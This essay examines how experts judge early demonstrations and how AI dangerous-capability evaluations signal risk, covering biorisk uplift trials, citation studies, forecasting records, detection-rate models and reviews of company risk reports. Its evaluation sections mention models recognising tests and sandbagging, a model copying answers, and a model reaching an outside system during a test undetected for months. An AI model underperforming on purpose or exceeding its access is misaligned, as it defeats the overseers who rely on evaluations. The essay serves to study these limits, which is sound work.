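Anthropic had also been uneasy about an earlier model, Mythos 5. It concluded that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it added protections against the development of new weapons anyway. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) takes this as a sign that companies need warning levels between thresholds.

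The CB-2 judgement is hard for outsiders to check because few people are qualified to run or mark the exercises behind it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) found that the judgement rested mostly on these exercises, in which people tried to get expert-level ideas and sound strategic advice from the model, and the model fell short.

Tests with trained biologists involve the people who may matter most, because a trained biologist can ask better questions than a novice and notice more of a model's mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that even basic university training in biology may let people gain more from a model than novices do. In a written exercise with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though none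 of their plans was fully workable.

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that the company found worrying, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. These cases show that trained people bring risky questions to AI models, but not how much the answers helped them.

### What would settle it

The most useful next step would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models and add a third group that gets correct instructions written by an expert. If the third group also failed, the main obstacle would be a lack of practical skill, and better advice from a model would make little difference. If the third group did well and the people using models matched it, the models of 2025 had failed because their advice was poor, and the danger would have grown since. If the third group did well but the people using models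 did worse, either the models would still be giving poor advice or the novices would still be using them badly.

The new trial would need to be much larger or use easier tasks. It would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial using tasks that about half the participants can finish could detect a difference with far fewer people, but those tasks would be less like building a virus. Including people with some biological training would fill a larger gap, because the laboratory trials so far have tested only novices.

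Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as models improve. Its first trial lasted eight weeks, but the results took another six months to appear, and by then the companies had released newer models.

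## How often early demonstrations are misjudged

Nobody knows what share of early demonstrations people misjudged, because nobody has counted them all. A list of famous cases can't show how common misjudgment is, because cases such as the Wright brothers' flights and cold fusion are famous partly for how people received them. Researchers have counted related things, such as papers that went uncited for years, prize-winning work that journals turned down, and forecasts that failed.

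The share of important demonstrations that a field missed is easily confused with the share of dismissed claims that were right. Suppose a field hears 1,000 bold claims, of which 20 are right. It dismisses 5 of the right ones and 970 of the 980 wrong ones. The field has missed a quarter of the right claims, but only 5 of the 975 claims it dismissed, or about one in 200, were right. Missing a quarter is a good reason for the field to check more claims, but a claim it dismissed is still almost certainly wrong.

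### Papers that wake up late

Citations make the attention a scientific paper receives fairly easy to count. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, Van Raan (2004) gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that researchers ignore for years and then suddenly start to cite. He searched a database of about 20 million articles for such papers, varying the length and depth of the neglect and the amount of attention that followed.

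In one version of the search, an article counted as a sleeping beauty if it averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48 qualified. Allowing up to two citations a year during the quiet period added 311. With even looser limits, van Raan found between 100 and 1,000 sleeping beauties a year, or 0.01% to 0.1% of all papers. Works in Progress' *Waking up science’s sleeping beauties* (2023) gives his rate as about 0.01%.

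Estimates of how often a little-cited paper later becomes widely cited, making it a "sleeping beauty", depend heavily on the limits used to define one. Van Raan's formula implies that papers that wake to twice as many citations are about 97 times rarer. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) used a shorter quiet period and found 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. With different limits, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) put the chance that a little-cited medical paper would become a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand.

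These figures are low partly because most papers never become important. Suppose 100 of a year's million papers go unnoticed at first and later become prominent. They are 0.01% of all papers, but if only 1,000 papers from that year ever become that prominent, they are 10% of the prominent ones. Van Raan did not count the prominent papers that researchers noticed straight away, so his figure cannot show how often researchers overlook important work at first.

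### A score without a cut-off

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed limits by giving every paper a score, which they called the beauty coefficient. They drew a straight line from the paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they then calculated:

(height of the line − actual citations) / actual citations

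If a paper had no citations in a year, they divided by 1. The beauty coefficient is the sum of these yearly results. Here are two invented papers that both start with no citations and peak at 12 in their fourth year:

| Year | Height of line | Late paper: citations | Late paper: result | Early paper: citations | Early paper: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | −0.63 |
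| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **11.5** | | **−1.2** |

A paper whose citations rise in a straight line scores zero. Long neglect produces very high scores. A paper with no citations for fifty years and then 100 in a single year would score 2,450. A real physics paper from 1951, rarely cited until 1994, scored 1,722.

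Ke and colleagues calculated the score for more than 22 million papers. Most scored low and a few scored extremely high, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. When the researchers reshuffled the citations at random, keeping them in chronological order, the highest score was only 30, so chance does not explain the high scores.

Van Raan had thought there were few sleeping beauties, but Ke and colleagues concluded that they are "far from exceptional". The two findings are compatible, because on a continuous scale the number of sleeping beauties depends on the threshold chosen. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that identifying them with the beauty coefficient still requires choosing a threshold. Works in Progress reports that the 2015 study raised the estimated share at least a hundredfold, but that comparison also needs a threshold,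 and Ke and colleagues deliberately did not set one.

### Why late citation is not dismissal

A paper can have few citations even when its method is widely used. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal components analysis, a way of summarising many measurements in a few numbers, rose sharply only in 2002. By then, according to Works in Progress, basic statistics courses already taught the method. Researchers had also routinely used Fisher's exact test and the Monte Carlo method for decades before citations of the original papers increased.

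Other papers were cited late because the equipment needed to test them did not exist yet. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Their paper made a headline in the New York Times, and Einstein and Niels Bohr debated it for the rest of their lives, but citations did not surge until the late 1980s. Conclusive experiments needed better lasers, which became available only in the early 1980s. The results went against Einstein's view, so this famous sleeping beauty became influential even though it was wrong.

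Francis Peyton Rous's work is closer to a missed demonstration. In 1911 he reported giving a healthy chicken cancer by injecting it with an extract of another chicken's tumour, from which he had filtered out the cells and bacteria. The cause was a virus, which he could not isolate, but other laboratories could have repeated the injection. Few researchers recognised the result's importance until after 1951, and Rous received a Nobel Prize in 1966.

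Ke and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring papers became important in a discipline other than their own. The original field may have judged these papers correctly for its own purposes, while the people who needed them had never seen them.

Some of the worst misjudgements also don't show up in citation counts. Fermi's 1934 uranium experiments would count as a prompt success, although physicists had failed to notice that the experiments showed fission. The Wrights' flights near Dayton would be missing because citation counts cover only papers.

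### Nobel-winning work that met resistance

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published a survey in *Science* of cases in which scientists had resisted discoveries. He argued that resistance from scientists had received less scrutiny than opposition from religion and ideology. In an email to the physicist Juan Miguel Campanario titled *resistance to scientific discovery*, Lederberg (2004) noted that 173 later publications had cited the survey.

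Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, searched laureates' autobiographies, lectures and interviews for similar cases. He found 19 future laureates who had met scepticism from other scientists and 24 who had met resistance from journal editors or peer reviewers. In 1980 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health turned down Mario Capecchi's proposal to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because it thought the method had almost no chance of working. When he applied again four years later with good evidence that it worked, the panel wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

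Many of the rejections were less serious. In 1937 Nature told Hans Krebs that it had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. It offered to keep his paper on how cells get energy from food until there was room, but Krebs sent it to another journal, which printed it within two months. Physical Review Letters rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of an effect in quantum physics because a referee found mistakes in it. Campanario accepts that this rejection was justified.

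By 2009 more than 500 people had won a Nobel Prize in science, so the two lists cover fewer than 9% of winners, even if no one appears on both. The true share could be much higher, since many laureates never wrote about their rejections. Campanario warns that his sample was unsystematic and cautions against generalising from it to all laureates.

Even a complete check of every laureate would leave out two groups. It would omit important work that scientists resisted so effectively that it never won anything, so it could miss the worst failures. It would also omit the unimportant and mistaken work that journals rejected, which anyone would need in order to judge the editors. Here are two imaginary journals:

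| | Important papers first rejected | Other papers first rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Journal A** | 20 of 100 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| **Journal B** | 20 of 100 | 8,000 of 10,000 |

Journal A's editors are as likely to reject an important paper as an ordinary one, while Journal B's are four times as likely to reject an ordinary paper as an important one. Someone who collects stories of rejected prizewinners will find 20 at each journal.

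Rejection is also a normal part of publishing. Adams, writing in The Scientist, describes a survey of ecologists who had published in leading journals. On average, journals had rejected 22% of each ecologist's papers at least once. If a discovery takes five papers to report, and each independently has a 22% chance of being rejected, there is a 71% chance that at least one will be (1 − 0.78⁵). A rejection in the history of a great discovery is therefore weak evidence that scientists resisted it.

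A survey of successful papers, whether or not they met resistance, comes closer to a rate. For *Rejecting highly cited papers*, Campanario and Acedo (2007) contacted 815 scientists who had written highly cited articles. Only 132 replied, of whom 85 (64%) reported trouble with referees, editors or other scientists. But scientists who had met trouble may have been more likely to reply. The true share of the 815 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of those who didn't reply had met trouble, to 94%, if all of them had.

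### Forecasts that expected too much

Overrating is easier to study, because some forecasters publish lists that others can check. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

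Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examines their statement that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading, because they gave some innovations on a second, "less likely" list a chance of up to 83%. If he is right, they expected about twice as many successes as they got.

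The success rate varied by subject. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kay, looking back at the same book, also concluded that progress had fallen far short of its expectations in everything except electronics. Some forecasts started from capabilities already demonstrated. The first laser dated from 1960, and the experts rated the forecast of many uses for lasers among the four best on the list. They rated the forecast of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation among the four worst, although the United States had dug a huge crater in Nevada with a nuclear explosion in 1962.

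Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar overall result for an earlier period. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise improved accuracy little, if at all, and people who predicted that things would stay the same were about as accurate as people who predicted change.

A 45% success rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Luu, who scored the records of several well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan made very cautious predictions and bet against rash ones. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare their record with. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) repeatedly had the same difficulty judging other long-range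 forecasts, because most were too vague to score and few forecasters had said how confident they were.

Gartner, a technology research company, publishes a yearly chart of new technologies, but the chart does not show how often engineers or investors expected too much. Gartner places each technology on a curve that rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers, and estimates how many years the technology needs to reach wide use. The estimates can be compared with what happened, but Gartner chooses the technologies afresh each year, and one that disappears from the chart may have failed, succeeded or changed its name. Gartner also decides where each technology belongs on the curve, so the comparison would mostly test Gartner's own judgement.

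### The dispute over famous mistakes

Much of the argument about how well experts judge new technology relies on a few stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in an essay that there will be no clear sign that everyone agrees means human-level AI is close. He pointed to Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away, Fermi's "remote possibility" and Rutherford's "moonshine". The philosopher Toby Ord used the same three stories in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, but made a more modest claim. He thought that when eminent scientists call a technology impossible, people have reason to doubt that it will arrive, "but not to bet our lives against it".

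Michael Aird replied in *Failures in technology forecasting*, arguing in part that the stories are less clear than they look. His more important objection was that the writers he was answering had probably looked for mistakes, or remembered the ones that suited their argument. He wrote that such a collection is almost as likely to exist if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time.

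Four hand-picked examples of mistaken forecasts are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts have made 10,000 public forecasts about technology. If 1% were wrong, there are 100 mistakes to choose from, and if 99% were wrong, there are 9,900. Someone looking for four mistakes could find them in either case. Four forecasts drawn at random would be much stronger evidence. The chance that all four were mistakes would be one in 100 million if experts were wrong 1% of the time, and 96% if they were wrong 99% of the time.

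Aird also noticed that Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all used the same few cases. He suggested that this might be weak evidence that clear mistakes are hard to find, but he thought it more likely that the three had read one another's work.

One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small group. If there have been only 100 important advances in technology, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2% of important advances did so. If both belong in the top 20, the figure is at least 10%. This is a good argument for a minimum, provided that people choose the important advances without considering which ones were surprising. It gives no maximum, and it depends on the surprises being real, which Aird had questioned.

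Another reader defended small samples in general, arguing that someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a great deal from weighing one. Aird agreed, but replied that the more serious problem was whether the sample was representative. The jelly baby comes out of the packet at random, whereas someone had picked the forecasts because they were wrong.

The most troubling reply for Aird came from a reader who argued that a critic can always find some reason to excuse a failed forecast. For example, Wright's forecast was private, Fermi's was badly worded, and much of the later nuclear work was secret. The reader doubted that these forecasts were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. If critics excuse every failure on such grounds but accept the successes without similar scrutiny, experts will look better at forecasting than they are. Aird said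 the point had improved his thinking.

Readers also disputed Aird's treatment of Rutherford. Aird had argued that the failure of Rutherford's prediction was less surprising because the prediction had annoyed Szilard into proving it wrong. One reader replied that this made matters worse, because the world is even harder to predict if confident dismissals provoke the discoveries they rule out. Aird partly conceded this but did not think forecasts usually backfire this way.

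Aird was right that the stories cannot show how often experts are wrong. Ord's conclusion still holds, because experts who call something "impossible" only have to be wrong sometimes to justify refusing to bet everyone's life on their judgment, and Rutherford's remark shows that they sometimes are. Yudkowsky's argument, however, depends on how often clear warnings have come, because he wrote that such a warning is "not how the history of technology has usually played out".

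### Forecasts recorded in advance

Forecasts recorded before the outcome avoid the problem of hand-picked examples, because the organisers choose the questions without knowing the answers. The best set for new technology comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

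Language models had already shown that they could write passable text, but OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. The participants were therefore judging an early demonstration while its importance was still unclear. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

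| AI result by mid-2025 | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

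Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures. But a general improvement in language models raised all the scores together, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The Olympiad result alone was 3.7 times as likely on the specialists' figure as on the superforecasters', which favours the specialists, but not overwhelmingly.

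The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups had forecast $4.50 and $3.50. Forecasters also expected too much of the AI models in Active Site's laboratory trial. Experts underestimated AI on these tests, but that doesn't mean they underestimate every new technology, or even everything about AI.

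Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups typically did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat extending the trend. The existing trend is a sensible starting point for judging a new demonstration, and a claim that progress will depart from it needs its own evidence.

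Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to what participants believed about catastrophes later in the century. Some longer forecasts can be scored in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### How to find the true rate

Researchers could estimate how often fields misjudge early demonstrations by choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. They could take a random sample of issues of newspapers, technical magazines and journals from, say, 1950 to 1990, and record every claim that somebody had done something new. They would need to count all of these claims, even though most would now be forgotten and many would be false.

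One group of historians would then read only what people wrote in the first five years after each claim. They would record who believed the claim, what people expected by what date, and whether anyone could have checked it with reasonable resources. A second group would judge how each claim had turned out after 25 years, without seeing the first group's notes. If the same people did both, knowing that a technology succeeded would make the early doubts look more foolish than they were. Both groups would need written rules for when to excuse a forecast as a joke or a private remark, and would have to apply them equally to successes and failures.

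The sample would have to be large. If 2% of the claims turned out to be important, 2,000 claims would yield only 40 important ones. If fields had missed 10 of those 40, the estimated miss rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 40%. Researchers who wanted only this rate could save work by starting from a list of important technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, has a collection of sudden jumps in technological progress that Kokotajlo suggested as a fairer sample than the famous stories. But its researchers chose cases that broke with earlier trends, which probably surprised people more often than ordinary advances did. A list of successes also cannot show how often fields overrate demonstrations or how often a dismissed claim is right.

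The size of such a study would matter even more if the rates differ between fields, as the forecasts about computers, carbon removal and nuclear excavation suggest. An average over all fields could be badly wrong for any one of them.

Forecasters could also start a new record by drawing 100 new demonstrations at random each year. They could ask specialists and superforecasters for the probability that each claim would hold up, and that the technology would reach a stated level of use within five and ten years, and use a simple trend rule to calculate the same probabilities. Nobody would have to reconstruct what people had believed, but the first ten-year results would not arrive until the late 2030s.

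## What dangerous-capability evaluations can and cannot signal

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can know the consequences. They rely partly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. An evaluation is a deliberate early demonstration, which people run hoping to see a small version of the danger while they still have time to respond.

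### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators start from a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into hospital networks. They design a task that stands in for it, such as breaking into a simulated network on isolated machines, and then try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the company responds, for example by delaying the release until it has dealt with the risk.

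Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. It includes giving the model better tools and prompts, training it further, and letting it try many times.

Company policies also set thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must act. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. OpenAI's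 *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, reports that further tests led the company to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done.

### What a success and a failure are worth

A model that completes a task can do at least that much in the test's setting, unless it copied the answer, as GPT-4 may have done in the Illinois hacking study. Outside that setting, the model might do worse against real defences, which AISI's test networks lacked, or better if users find methods that the evaluators never tried.

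Failures are harder to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw in which a program writes more data than its memory space can hold. When a Google team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% result was far below what the model could do.

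How much a failure should reassure people depends on how likely the evaluators were to find the ability if it was there. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability:

| | Thorough testing finds 90% of cases | Quick testing finds 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail the test | 20 | 140 |
| Harmless models that fail the test | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after failing | 2.4% | 14.9% |

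If the probability that a model has a dangerous capability is 20% before testing, a failure to show it in thorough testing lowers that to about 2%, but a failure in quick testing lowers it only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. But they go too far if they mean that a failure can never be strong evidence. Evaluators can keep adding effort until the scores stop rising, or check whether their methods bring out an ability they know a model has.

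Evaluators often have little time to test a model. In September 2026, METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, summarised an evaluation of how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research (METR, 2026). Its own testing used five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

Evaluators assessing misuse risk only have to find the capabilities an attacker could find, not everything a model can do. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model or the company lets anyone download it, and a hostile government might be better than they are at eliciting capabilities.

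A model acting on its own is harder to evaluate, because it might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of right answers can overcome this, but people can't supply examples of a kind of attack they haven't thought of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

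### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how evaluations track danger as AI improves. It has four main variables:

- **yₜ** is how dangerous the best AI systems really are at time t, on a single scale.
- **ŷ** is the highest level of danger that any test has detected so far.
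- **y*** is the threshold that evaluators want to notice.
- **r** is the detection rate, which measures how sensitive the tests are at a given level of danger.

Tests for abilities that the AI does not have always fail, so ŷ can never be higher than yₜ. As the AI moves further past the threshold, more tests have a chance to detect the crossing. If r is the same at every level, the chance that they have all missed it is:

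e^(−r × (yₜ − y*))

In one example the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level in each step of time. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce their results:

| | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing noticed within one step | 39% | 86% |
| Crossing noticed within two steps | 63% | 98% |
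| Crossing still unnoticed at level 10 | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| Average delay, if noticed | 1.5 steps | 0.5 steps |

If a step lasts six months, the better tests cut the average delay from nine months to three. Their detection rate is four times as high, but the delay falls by only two-thirds because the average excludes crossings that the weaker tests never detect.

Gaps in the tests do more damage. Suppose evaluators have few tests for anything above level 6, so the detection rate there falls to 0.1. The weaker set of tests then misses the crossing altogether 40% of the time, and the stronger set about 10% of the time. Something similar is happening in real evaluations. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests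 to separate them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests for abilities just beyond those of current AI and tests for much more severe dangers. Evaluators who build only the easier tests fall further behind as AI improves. Those who test only for the severe dangers may not see AI approaching that level, and so may have no response ready.

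The delays in the example are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered a case study but found it too hard to work out detection rates from published evaluations. Their model also leaves out false positives, and it treats each level of danger as an independent chance of detection. If all the tests depend on the same poor elicitation, they will tend to fail together, and the real delay could be much longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that one of the company's models got into an outside system during a test in January, and that the company discovered this only in August.

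### Do weaker abilities come first?

Detecting a dangerous ability once a model has it may be too late, since someone could steal the model before its release, or the model could do harm inside the company. Companies therefore also look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model shows a precursor, the company is supposed to stop until it has better precautions. If it shows none, the company assumes it can safely train a somewhat stronger model.

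Testing for a precursor can give early warning of a dangerous ability only if the ability cannot develop without the precursor, evaluators notice the precursor, and they have enough time to respond. Suppose a precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability and the company tests every six months. There is a two in three chance that a test falls within those four months. If the company then needs three months to prepare safeguards, the test has to fall within the first month, and the chance drops to one in six.

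Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor ability may not appear before the dangerous one, because a single underlying improvement could produce both together. Better tools can have the same effect. They raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71% without any new training, so there was no intermediate model to test.

The history of AI hacking offers some evidence that dangerous capabilities have precursors. Models could exploit flaws that people had described to them before they could reliably find and exploit unknown ones. Barnett and Thiergart themselves expect a model to learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But precursors are easier to identify afterwards than in advance. Fermi's team could use theory to work out how close their reactor was to a self-sustaining chain reaction, but nobody has a comparable theory of how language models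 gain abilities.

Precursors are still worth looking for, because a warning that comes most of the time is useful. But their absence is weak evidence that the next model will be safe.

### When a weak signal is worth acting on

A simple rule shows when a precaution is worth taking before anyone is sure. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, A the loss that acting now would avoid, and C the cost of acting. On average, acting pays if:

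p × A > C

A covers only the avoidable loss. If a precaution would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, A is $500 million. Suppose that precaution costs $10 million. It is worth taking if the probability is above 2% (10 / 500). Here are the costs if a test result puts the probability at 5%:

| | Danger is real (5%) | Danger is not real (95%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | $10 million | $10 million (false alarm) | $10 million |
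| **Do not act** | $500 million (miss) | Nothing | $25 million |

Acting is the better choice, although it will probably prove unnecessary. Over 100 such warnings, a company that always acted would spend $1 billion and avoid $2.5 billion in losses. It would also raise 95 false alarms, and many people would think it had terrible judgement.

That reputation may lead people to ignore the next warning. If each false alarm did another $20 million of damage this way, the average cost of acting would rise to $29 million (10 + 0.95 × 20), and the company would do better to wait or find a less public precaution.

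Often nobody can say whether a probability is 1% or 10%. This does not matter if the whole range is on the same side of the break-even point. If the avoidable loss were $20 billion, the break-even point would be 0.05%, and even the 1% estimate would justify acting. If the break-even point were 2%, the right decision would depend on where in the range the probability lies, and it would usually be sensible to take a cheap, reversible step while running more tests.

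OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. "Cannot rule out" is as vague as Fermi's "remote possibility", since it could describe a 2% chance or a 60% one, but pausing some internal work for a few weeks was reasonable at either figure. The later precautions were more disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its safeguards to mistake some legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to security.

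The rule is least useful for tiny probabilities of enormous losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion would justify spending $100 million, while a one-in-a-billion chance would justify only $100,000. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so the calculation can be used to justify almost any policy. Precautions can also cause unlikely disasters, for instance if a careful company's delay lets a careless rival take the lead. Evidence that would change the probability estimate is more useful here than another calculation.

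### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. It released only a small version, with 124 million weights, and held back the largest, with about 1.5 billion. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release.

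Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the results. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had not shown that the model would help anyone deceive people.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this left time to study each version's risks and benefits before releasing the next. In August, OpenAI released a version half the size of the largest and planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the smaller version led it to reconsider. That month, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model.

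OpenAI released the original model on 5 November. By then it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had noticed people discussing the model's potential for spam and phishing. It had found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and it thought misuse would become more likely as the writing became more reliable and coherent.

The lack of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless or that holding it back had worked. The first explanation is more likely, because anyone could download a full-sized copy from August and the original from November, and no wave of AI-written deception followed either release. The announcement was a false alarm about GPT-2 but an early, correct warning about language models, since people now use much better ones to write scams and propaganda.

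The delay also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the largest version, and even a small chance of serious misuse could justify that. OpenAI's mistake was to announce a danger it had barely measured, without setting a threshold or running an uplift study. Outsiders had little evidence beyond the company's word, so some suspicion was natural, as it was later with Mythos Preview. With Astra, OpenAI at least had a written threshold and test results to compare with it.

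### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Six months earlier it had rated this risk "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

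They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating from such methods is weak evidence of low risk, since the rating might have been much the same if the risk had been greater. The reassurance from models' limited abilities will also disappear as the models improve.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

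METR reached similar conclusions about a different danger, that models might automate AI research and make progress too fast to control. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk had been very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

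In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

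### Do warnings lead to action?

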